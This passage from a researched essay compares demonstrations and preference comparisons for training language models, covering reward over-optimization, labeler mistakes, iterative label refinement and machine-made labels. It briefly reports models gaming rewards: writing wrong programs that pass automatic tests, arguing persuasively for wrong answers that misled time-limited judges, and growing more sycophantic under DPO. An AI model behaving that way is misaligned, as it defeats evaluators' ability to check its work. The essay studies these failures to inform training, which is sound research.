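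The developer can ease this problem by keeping the old comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of training, using a large reward model instead of human labelers to provide preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. Training on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the newest ones was less effective but still prevented the collapse that followed heavy optimization in the first round, even though each reward model had no more data than before. Gains tapered off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

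These gains also required four times as many labels as a single round, and the experiment doesn't show how well the same number would have worked if bought all at once. Demonstrations had a protective role too, since the most reliable approach was to restart each round from the SFT model, which was trained on them. Restarting discards some of the previous round's progress, but a badly over-optimized policy was hard to repair.

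Reward-model ensembles score each answer with several models and use the average or the lowest score. They need no extra labels, but all the models have to run during training. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the small reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using only the latest one. With reward models about twice as large, ensembles nearly matched the results of pooling all the data. An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes, so it can't correct a bias that all of them learned from the same labelers.

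Developers can also target known biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues added synthetic training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent without lowering their overall benchmark performance. The method needed no new human preference labels for training, but it works only for biases the developer has already identified. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with false beliefs. This requires a program to detect such agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

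Demonstrations can limit exploitation more directly. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reward the policy for matching a demonstration's score instead of getting the highest score possible. If $y_d$ is the demonstration for prompt $x$, the new reward is

$$R(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\big)^2.$$

If the demonstration scores 1.2, an answer that scores 1.1 gets a reward of −0.01, while one that scores 2.0 gets −0.64. Training therefore doesn't push the policy toward extreme scores. When the researchers trained a model to write positive movie reviews with no KL penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning produced very unnatural text with almost perfect scores. Their method kept the scores close to those of real reviews and performed about as well as a carefully tuned KL penalty.

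This method requires a demonstration for every training prompt. It also removes the chance to score higher than the demonstrators, which is one of the main reasons to buy comparisons. Rita and colleagues didn't need to buy new demonstrations for their summarization test because they used summaries that annotators had already preferred.

### Label type is only part of the explanation

A model can exploit a reward that involves no comparisons. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from two automatic tests, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed them. Any incomplete score creates a similar risk once a model is trained to maximize it. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model improved at the task and its wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

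Judges with better information can therefore make comparisons much safer, even under the same amount of optimization. Less optimization also helps. Best-of-4 selects from answers the model would have given anyway, so it is unlikely to find a rare answer that exploits the reward model, whereas long reinforcement learning can make such an answer common. A developer with a small or unreliable set of comparisons can still use them with light optimization, such as best-of-4.

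The type of training matters even when the answers are the same. In the Olmo 3 experiments by Blank and colleagues, DPO increased sycophancy more than SFT on the preferred answers did. But the labels came from models, and the experiment did not equalize the cost of the two kinds of data. SFT has a different weakness, since it copies the demonstrators' errors.

None of these studies compares exploitation under equal spending on demonstrations and comparisons. The book-summary experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to equal spending, but labelers also judged the finished summaries. If the model had learned to exploit a weakness the labelers shared, they would have rated the result as an improvement. To measure the difference, researchers would need a second group of judges with more time and full access to the books, and would have to test the models at several levels of optimization.

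## What if the labelers are often wrong?

Labelers' mistakes weaken both kinds of data, but SFT can tolerate them better than DPO. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) deliberately trained models on flawed demonstrations and flawed comparisons. SFT still produced models that outperformed their teachers, while DPO added little or nothing. This counts against one of the main arguments for comparisons, that people can judge answers they couldn't have written.

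### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based the research plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. A demonstrator has to know a nearly optimal way to do the task, while a judge only has to recognize a good result. Reinforcement learning can then find the steps that lead to it. If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves.

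Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception to the rule that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Someone who doesn't know whether the answer is yes can't tell whether a model's "yes" is correct. They expect judging to become easier again if the model must also explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. But this depends on what the judge can look up. In the story-question experiment by Wen and colleagues, the models learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers, and judges given three minutes often believed them.

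In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI alignment writer John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and thinks that checking is often hard. Wentworth expects that a close study of almost any household product would reveal a flaw that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws.

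Comments on the post give examples closer to labeling. A customer who receives a lot of code from a contractor can't easily tell whether it has security holes, and a reader can rarely tell from one medical paper whether its result is correct. Writers can also stay within what they understand, while a checker has to assess whatever someone else has written.

Other comments defend checking. A buyer only needs a product that is worth its price, and a reviewer can reject work that is too hard to follow. The danger comes when the reviewer feels sure but has missed something. A labeler comparing two answers usually can't reject both, but has an easier task, because they only have to decide which is better.

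The two sides are partly thinking of different tasks. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of each kind:

| Task | Which is easier? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Judging | Anyone can check a finished grid against the rules |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | Neither | The checker has to do the sum again |
| Essay with many factual claims | Writing | The checker has to research every claim |
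| New diet | Proposing one | Testing its benefits would take years |

As Wei points out, a developer can make judging easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. This takes work at the start but makes every later judgment faster and more accurate.

Comparisons can have an advantage even when the labeler has to redo the task to check it. Suppose one of two answers is correct. The labeler solves the problem independently, is right with probability $q$, and picks the answer that matches. If the labeler's solution is wrong, it matches the wrong answer with probability $w$. If it matches neither, the labeler guesses. The probability of choosing the correct answer is then

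$$q + \frac{(1-q)(1-w)}{2}.$$

A labeler who solves 60 percent of problems would write a correct demonstration 60 percent of the time. The same labeler would do better at choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer, partly because guessing is right half the time. Let $w$ be the chance that, when the labeler would get a problem wrong, the incorrect answer shown is the one they would have given. The labeler would choose correctly 78 percent of the time if $w$ is 10 percent, but only 64 percent of the time if $w$ is 80 percent. Comparisons therefore help less when the model makes the same mistakes as its labelers, which is likely if it learned from their demonstrations.

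### Mistakes the model copies

SFT makes the demonstrated answer more probable whether or not it is correct. Ye and colleagues cite earlier findings that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, reproduces the kinds of bugs programmers write, and that ChatGPT training data contained errors even in answers rated "flawless."

If some labelers are much better than others, the developer can give their work more weight. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this without knowing in advance who is reliable. Their method applies to tasks in which the labeler chooses from a list of $K$ possible answers. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

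$$P(\text{labeler } i \text{ chooses } y \mid x) = e_i\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-e_i}{K}.$$

The number $e_i$ is labeler $i$'s estimated expertise, between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it together with the model. A labeler whose choices fit the pattern in the rest of the data gets a high value. Suppose there are four possible answers and the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 5 percent. If the labeler's expertise is 0.9, training pushes the model toward that choice about 64 percent as strongly as ordinary SFT would. If it is 0.1, training pushes only 2 percent as strongly as ordinary SFT.

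The researchers tested this on three sets of real labels from crowdworkers whose accuracy varied widely. In one set, workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9 to 100 percent. The method beat the best alternative, such as a majority vote, by 2.9 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice questions with simulated labelers, it beat ordinary SFT on the same labels by 5.0 points. It also works when each example has only one label, so the developer doesn't have to pay for several judgments of the same example.

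These tests favored the method somewhat, because the researchers built each pool from the most and least accurate workers. The largest model had only 780 million parameters. The method also doesn't extend easily to written demonstrations, where a careless labeler has no short list of possible answers to guess from.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Even a correct demonstration can make a model less accurate. If a labeler includes a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining, SFT trains the model to state something it has no basis for. Researchers have long suspected that this teaches models to make things up.

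Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S model. They asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer and as well known if its most probable answer was always right. Then they fine-tuned the model on different kinds of facts and tested it on new questions. The table shows its accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and after 50 passes.

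| Facts used for training | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. It learned these facts slowly, so most of the damage came late. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown facts from a mixed dataset made almost no difference. Stopping early therefore protects the model's knowledge, but the WebGPT answers usually kept improving past the point where researchers commonly stop SFT. A developer should check factual accuracy as well as labelers' preferences when deciding how long to train.

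Later experiments suggest that the new facts interfere with old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when the unknown facts were left out.

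The researchers then taught the model invented facts about places. When the made-up names resembled real ones, the model forgot facts about real places, and the forgetting grew quickly with the number of new facts. When the names were random strings of characters, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. If SFT did harm only by teaching the model to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should have had a similar effect.

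Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2 by adding a KL penalty to SFT. The penalty requires no new labels. It keeps the model's predictions close to those of a copy that has learned the question format but none of the new facts. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the same method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers less helpful.

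The harm from unknown facts also depends on how they are distributed. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth. When every training example about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Even a small amount of new material did serious harm if the model saw no familiar examples of the same kind. Adding a few known facts near the end of training reversed much of the harm. A developer buying demonstrations on a specialized subject should therefore include some material the model already knows.

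These experiments measure whether a model loses knowledge it had. A related problem is that it may guess when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stick to What You Know*, using 3,468 demonstrations that volunteers and crowdworkers had written for a public dataset. They had GPT-5 mini break each answer into separate claims and write five questions about each factual one. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered every question twice. If it couldn't recall a claim consistently, GPT-5 mini removed the claim from the demonstration, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little remained.

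About 79 percent of the factual claims passed this test. The researchers then used SFT to train one model on the original demonstrations and another on the trimmed ones, and asked both for biographies of 500 people.

| Result on 500 biographies | Original demonstrations | Trimmed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that the evidence supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Supported claims in total | 5,061 | 2,561 |
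| Refusals | 4 | 252 |

The model became more accurate largely by declining to write about people it had little information about. It gave half as many correct facts in total, and on other tests it refused more questions it could have answered. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a false statement is compared with a missing answer. Its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell by only 0.9 points.

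To isolate the cause, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. With only known claims, 51.8 percent of the claims in the biographies were supported. That fell to 39.5 percent when half the training claims were unknown and 39.1 percent when all were. Buying more demonstrations doesn't solve the problem by itself. After SFT on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset, only 34.4 percent of the same base model's claims in biographies were supported.

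Preference optimization may repair some of this damage. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, Becker and colleagues found that the supported share rose from 30.7 percent after SFT to 45.7 percent after DPO, while refusals rose from 9 to 200. On a broader set of subjects, however, the share fell from 77.9 to 76.6 percent. DPO also used different data from SFT, so the comparisons may not explain all of the improvement.

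These findings complicate the case for hiring experts to write demonstrations. An expert's answer is most useful when it contains something the model couldn't have written, but a few such answers are a poor way to teach it new facts. Becker and colleagues think it is better to add knowledge through further pretraining or through retrieval, which gives the model documents to consult. Expert demonstrations make more sense for teaching a method, such as how to structure a legal argument.

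### Style without substance

A model can also imitate the style of a good answer without its accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

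But on factual questions with known answers that people had typed into Google, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from 17 to 10 percent after this training, compared with 31 percent for ChatGPT. Almost all the imitating models' answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57 percent before training. The same crowdworkers often missed these errors, so their comparisons would have done little to correct them.

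Narrower demonstrations worked better. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions, its accuracy rose to 22 percent. Imitation can therefore improve a particular skill when the examples cover it, even if it doesn't close a broad gap in knowledge.

Sometimes the style itself is useful. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) examines a model that learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. On competition mathematics, the student used logical connectives and humanlike expressions about as often as its teacher. The paper links this way of reasoning to the student's advantage over models trained by reinforcement learning without SFT. Unlike a confident tone, which doesn't make a factual answer more accurate, a habit of checking and reconsidering can lead to a better solution.

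Developers also can't be sure that people wrote the demonstrations they buy. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text. The estimate is from the first half of 2023 and covers a task that chatbots do easily, so it may not apply to other work.

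When labelers use a chatbot to write their answers, the developer pays human rates for text it could have generated for a fraction of a cent. The answers also carry the chatbot's errors and style, and many labelers may make the same mistakes because they used the same chatbot. Labelers can also ask a chatbot to make comparisons, which may be harder to detect because a comparison leaves no text to analyze.

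### When both kinds of label are unreliable

To study unreliable labels, researchers need tasks that labelers often get wrong but that have known answers. Ye and colleagues used small language models as weak labelers for larger ones, and then repeated part of the work with people who had little time. They tried four combinations with models:

| Task | Labeler | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
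| Grade-school mathematics | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| Writing database queries in SQL | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| Following instructions and refusing unsafe ones | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

For each combination, the researchers trained the small model on correct answers to half of the prompts. They also trained a copy of it to pick the correct answer over worse ones. The small model then wrote demonstrations for the other half of the prompts, and the copy compared pairs of the larger model's answers.

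In all four cases, the larger model outperformed the small one after SFT on the small model's flawed demonstrations. Ye and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization. The larger model had probably learned much of what it needed in pretraining, and some of the small model's mistakes may have been too irregular to learn. But the larger model still learned some mistakes, and it did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

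Training on comparisons with DPO did little to close this gap. In the first mathematics setting, accuracy was 35.9 percent after one round of DPO and fell to 34.1 percent by the fourth. These runs used only the 15 percent of comparisons about which the judge was most confident. With all the comparisons, accuracy after the first round was 32 percent.

DPO failed when both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable. When a judge that always chose the better answer replaced the weak one, DPO improved the model even after SFT on flawed demonstrations, so flawed demonstrations alone don't prevent DPO from working.

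Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the strength of the KL constraint, $\beta$. A model that has copied many mistakes has to change a lot, which requires a weak constraint. But if the comparisons are unreliable, a weak constraint leads to over-optimization. The formula for the best policy shows why a single value of $\beta$ can't easily both allow a large change and prevent over-optimization. Suppose the model chooses between a correct answer and a wrong one, and their learned scores differ by one point.

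| Situation | Correct answer before | After, $\beta = 1$ | After, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has copied a mistake, and the scores favor the correct answer | 10% | 23% | More than 99.9% |
| The model is usually right, but the scores favor the wrong answer | 90% | 77% | Less than 0.1% |

With the strong constraint, $\beta = 1$, the copied mistake mostly survives. With the weak constraint, $\beta = 0.1$, the model corrects it but also adopts the judge's mistake almost completely. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. Weaker constraints worked better when the comparisons were perfect, but when they were unreliable, DPO helped only within a narrow range of strong constraints.

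### Using comparisons to correct the demonstrations

Their remedy, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations. Each round has six steps:

1. Split the current demonstrations randomly into two halves.
2. Run SFT on each half separately to get two models.
3. Have each model write new answers to the prompts it did not train on.
4. Ask a labeler to compare each new answer with the current demonstration for the same prompt.
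5. Replace the demonstrations for which the labeler preferred the new answer. If there are too many, make only the replacements about which the labeler was most confident. The limit was 15 percent of the dataset per round in the model experiments.
6. Run SFT on the whole revised dataset, starting again from the base model.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its own training examples. Starting again from the base model avoids carrying over the previous model's errors. A wrong comparison can still put a bad answer into the dataset, but SFT only trains the model to imitate that answer and doesn't magnify the error.

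The table shows accuracy in the first mathematics setting. The second row is for DPO on pairs of the kind ILR uses, each containing a demonstration and a new answer. The third row is for a version of DPO designed to tolerate incorrect comparisons.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on demonstrations and new answers | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
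| DPO adjusted for noise | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The second row suggests that ILR's advantage comes from how it uses the comparisons, not from which answers the judge sees. The noise-tolerant version may have helped so little because it assumes errors are random, whereas a small model repeatedly gets the same kinds of problem wrong. ILR also beat DPO in the other three settings, and in mathematics its gain was larger for the 70-billion-parameter model.

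The comparisons were needed even though they were unreliable. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking the judge, performance fell on every task. Becker and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the demonstrations for fact-seeking prompts with the base model's own answers. When they didn't check those answers, 34.0 percent of the claims in biographies were supported, slightly less than with the original demonstrations. When they kept only claims that Wikipedia supported, the share rose to 42.3 percent.

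According to Ye and colleagues, the demonstrations improve as long as the labeler chooses the better answer more than half the time. That is enough only if the new answers are about as accurate as the demonstrations. Let $d$ be the share of demonstrations that are correct, $g$ the share of new answers that are correct, and $p$ the labeler's accuracy when exactly one of the two is right. If the demonstrations and new answers go wrong independently, and the developer makes every replacement the labeler prefers, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

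$$(1-d)\,g\,p \;-\; d\,(1-g)\,(1-p).$$

The first term counts the mistakes that the method corrects, and the second counts the correct demonstrations that it replaces with wrong ones. With $d = 30$ percent, $g = 36$ percent and $p = 60$ percent, the share of correct demonstrations rises by about 7 points. With $d = 80$ percent and $g = 40$ percent, the same labeler would lower it by about 14 points. The dataset would improve only if $p$ exceeded 86 percent, which is slightly above the accuracy implied by the agreement rate among WebGPT labelers. ILR therefore suits a model that is already about as good as its demonstrators, but it is a risky way to revise experts' work.

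### The test with people

Ye and colleagues then hired online workers to write answers to 1,000 Alpaca instructions, with one to two minutes for each. The time limit was meant to produce mistakes, since the task was not especially hard. In other tasks, workers compared pairs of answers, with 30 seconds to a minute for each pair. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B for two rounds with ILR and two with DPO, collecting 1,000 comparisons per round for each method. GPT-4o judged the results.

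One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a nonexistent forest. The model's new answer explained that the term refers to a machine learning method, and a labeler chose it to replace the worker's. In each round, labelers preferred the new answer with at least moderate confidence for about 20 percent of the instructions. They chose new answers less often in the second round, so the gains might shrink if the process continued.

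ILR improved the model quickly and steadily over the two rounds. DPO with a weak constraint improved it at first and then leveled off, while DPO with a strong constraint improved it only slowly. The researchers note that this looks most like their simulations with flawed demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so the workers probably judged fairly well even in a hurry. The human test therefore supports ILR, but it doesn't show that DPO fails when people's comparisons are poor, because the evidence for that comes from small models acting as judges.

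Workers in a hurry may also make different mistakes from workers who lack knowledge. A hurried worker might write too little or misread a question, while someone who doesn't know the subject might be wrong in the same way every time. Ye and colleagues suggest competition mathematics or harder programming as a closer test. They also used only DPO and related methods, and bad comparisons might affect a separate reward model differently.

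If workers took the midpoint of each time limit, the 1,000 demonstrations took about 25 hours to write, and the 2,000 comparisons for ILR took another 25. The researchers did not test spending the second 25 hours on the demonstrations instead. Giving each writer twice as long might have prevented many of the mistakes that the comparisons were later used to correct.

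## Can one kind of label, or a machine's label, replace the other?

A labeler can often produce both a demonstration and a comparison for one payment. For routine comparisons, a developer may not need a labeler, since machine-made pairs did at least as well as human-labeled ones in a recent test whenever the budgets were equal. People are harder to replace when none of the model's answers is good enough, or when someone has to check the machine's judgments.

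### Two kinds of data from one label

Each way of converting a label relies on an assumption:

| The labeler provides | Use as a demonstration | Use as a comparison | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two answers | The chosen answer | The pair itself | The chosen answer is good enough to imitate |
| An edited answer | The edited answer | The edited answer over the original | The edit is an improvement |
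| A written answer | The written answer | The written answer over the model's own | The person writes better than the model |

A model can be trained to imitate the chosen answer in a preference comparison at no extra annotation cost. But if that same model wrote the answer, the answer only demonstrates something the model could already write.

Annotators can add what a model left out by editing its answer. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators compared answers from two models and rated how much better the preferred answer was. They could then improve the preferred answer by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback. The edited answer ranks above the preferred one, which ranks above the rejected one, so a single task can yield three preference pairs and a new demonstration.

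In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed three ways of collecting both demonstrations and preference comparisons. Three annotators worked on 21 image-description prompts, and none saw the same prompt twice. In the first method, they ranked four answers from a model and noted whether the best was good enough to use as a demonstration. In the second, they edited an answer by hand until it was good enough. In the third, which used the team's own tool, they replaced the first wrong word, let the model rewrite everything after it, and repeated this until the answer was good. The table converts the average times into hourly output.

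| Method | Seconds per prompt | Usable demonstrations per hour | Pairs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four answers | 684 | 2.8 | 32 |
| Editing by hand | 711 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Correcting a word and regenerating | 516 | 7.0 | 52 |

Ranking produced a usable demonstration for only 11 of the 21 prompts. For the other 10, none of the four answers was good enough. Ranking took a median of 336 seconds, about the same as the correction tool's 330 seconds, but its average was much higher because hard prompts required reviewing four long answers. The correction tool saved time over hand editing partly because an error in a description often recurs, and after the annotator fixed it once, the model usually stayed consistent with the correction.

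The pair counts exaggerate the differences. The six pairs from a ranking of four answers overlap, and pairs from successive corrections share much of their text. The study was also very small, compared whole tools rather than methods alone, and did not train a model on the results.

Hand editing also moved the answers further from the model's own writing. The SFT loss per token, converted from the perplexities Yang and colleagues report, was about 0.16 for unedited answers, 0.17 for corrected ones and 0.47 for hand-edited ones. A low loss means the model has less unfamiliar wording to learn. It doesn't prove that the answer is a better demonstration, because anything new to the model also raises the loss.

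*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* provides a rare test of two kinds of label that take nearly the same labeler time. Marking disliked phrases for the model to rewrite took only 9 percent longer than a plain comparison. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting data in several ways, and four people compared the finished models' answers. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess.

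| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the rewritten answers | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| Rewritten answers preferred to the originals | 1612 |
| Each step of the rewriting preferred to the one before | 1634 |

The 147-point gap between ordinary comparisons and full rewrites implies a win rate of about 70 percent. SFT alone on the same rewritten answers brought no improvement, which fits the earlier finding that a model can learn from a contrast between answers even when it has little to gain from imitating them. But the test was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between ordinary comparisons and the best method runs from 4 to 247 points. The models trained on rewrites also went through SFT first and were trained with a different preference loss.

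People who use a model at work often edit its drafts, which creates such data without a labeling project. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) begins a theoretical analysis of how to learn from these edits.

### Ranking a demonstration above the model's own answers

A developer who has only demonstrations can turn them into comparisons by assuming that each one beats whatever the model writes. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, use this idea to adapt a model to one person's writing. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

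1. Run a short SFT stage on a handful of demonstrations. The resulting model is both the starting policy and the fixed reference model.
2. Have the current policy write several answers to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Build training batches from three kinds of pairs. In 70 percent, the demonstration beats an answer from the current policy. In 20 percent, it beats an answer from an earlier version. In the last 10 percent, a later version's answer beats an earlier version's.
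4. Update the policy with DPO, then return to step 2.

With seven demonstrations and ten new answers to each, every round adds 70 pairs in which the demonstration wins, without any further human work.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors, with seven emails, blog posts or news articles from each. They trained a separate Mistral 7B model for each author, and GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like that author. In a separate study, 16 people each supplied four emails and then judged new ones without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against all the others, so the DITTO row isn't its win rate against SFT alone.

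| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | Study with 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |

DITTO beat SFT in all three tests, although both used the same human writing. Generating all the answers at the start, instead of generating new ones during training, lowered DITTO's win rate on emails and blogs from 70.1 to 57.3 percent. Replacing the reference model after every round lowered the win rate to 45.8 percent, probably because the model overfit.

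The team also compared demonstrations with human comparisons. One researcher wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of model answers. DPO did not come close to DITTO when the pairs came from the original model. Even when they came from a model already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations, 500 pairs were not enough for DPO to match DITTO. If writing an email took ten minutes and judging a pair took one, the demonstrations would have taken 40 minutes and the comparisons more than eight hours.

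This result comes from one person and a task that suits demonstrations unusually well. When the goal is to write like a particular person, the model needs to learn the wording of the demonstrations. The model's own answers rarely sounded like that person, so few comparisons included an answer in the right style to prefer.

DITTO assumes that the person's answer is better than the model's, which becomes risky when the model writes as well as its labelers. Meta's researchers found that the Llama 2 SFT model often did. If the person's answer were better only half the time, the pairs would contain no information about quality, but every pair would still favor the person's habits, such as writing short replies. DPO could then train the model to take those habits further than any labeler would. Iterative label refinement avoids the assumption by asking a labeler which answer is better, which requires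 a comparison for each pair.

DITTO also never marks a model's answer as better than a demonstration, so it loses much of the benefit of comparisons for a capable model. The specialized models also lost some general ability and often refused to write programs. The researchers solved this by sending general requests to the original model.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to large datasets. Its method, SPIN, trains a model to prefer the answers in its SFT dataset to its own, then repeats the process with the improved model. The starting model had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through SFT on about 200,000 conversations, 50,000 of which SPIN reused. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, while more SFT on the original data gained less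 than one point.

The first round did about as well as DPO on 62,000 new pairs judged by GPT-4, and the second did better. A developer may therefore get more out of demonstrations it has already paid for before buying comparisons. However, an OpenAI model had written the "human" answers in this dataset. Chen and colleagues also prove that the method stops improving the model once its answers are indistinguishable from the demonstrations, so the quality of the demonstrations limits how good the model can become.

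The idea has since spread to image generation. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) built 512 preference pairs from professional photographs. An image model trained on them was competitive with one trained on a far larger set of human comparisons.

### Human and machine comparisons at the same price

Machine-made comparisons cost so much less than human ones that comparing equal numbers of each is of little help to a buyer. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what the same amount of money buys. It estimates that a human-labeled pair costs $1.30, while a machine-made pair costs about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 machine-made ones.

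The human pairs came from existing datasets. For the machine-made pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the prompts and two answers to each, and Qwen3 32B judged every pair 32 times; the majority verdict decided the label. The researchers trained base versions of Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs, so each label served as both a demonstration and a comparison. Finally, gpt-oss-20b judged the trained models' answers against reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

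At every budget from $100 to $1,000, machine-made pairs did as well as or better than every human dataset. Most of their benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate leveled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that stopped in the middle of a sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. A developer can check for this warning sign without paying for judgments.

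Human data kept improving. With 10,000 human pairs, at an estimated $13,000, Llama and Qwen did better on helpfulness than with any amount of machine-made data tested, but Olmo did not. On summarization, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rates were 59 percent with human data and 72 percent with machine-made data. For Qwen, small amounts of human data did harm:

| Human summary pairs | Estimated cost | Qwen's win rate |
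|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Mixing the two sources rarely helped either. When the researchers spent 95 to 99 percent of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on machine-made ones, the average result almost never beat the better source alone. Machine-made pairs cost so much less that, for helpfulness, they outnumbered human pairs even in the 99 percent split. The researchers didn't select human pairs to target the machine's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few selected that way would help.

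### How far the result goes

The test at small budgets may mainly measure how quickly a base model learns to act like an assistant. Before training, Olmo and Llama almost never won on summarization. Thousands of pairs written by an instruction-trained model gave them many more examples of a clean summary than a few hundred human pairs did. The summarization judge was also told to heavily penalize repetition, exposed reasoning and excessive length. A model that has already been through SFT needs such examples less, so its developer might see a smaller advantage for machine-made data.

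A model judge might also prefer answers chosen by another model. To check this, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72 and 76 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. On summarization, the judge agreed with them 78 and 66 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 60 percent of the time. The judge agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but 50 comparisons per task are too few to rule out a bias large enough to affect the results.

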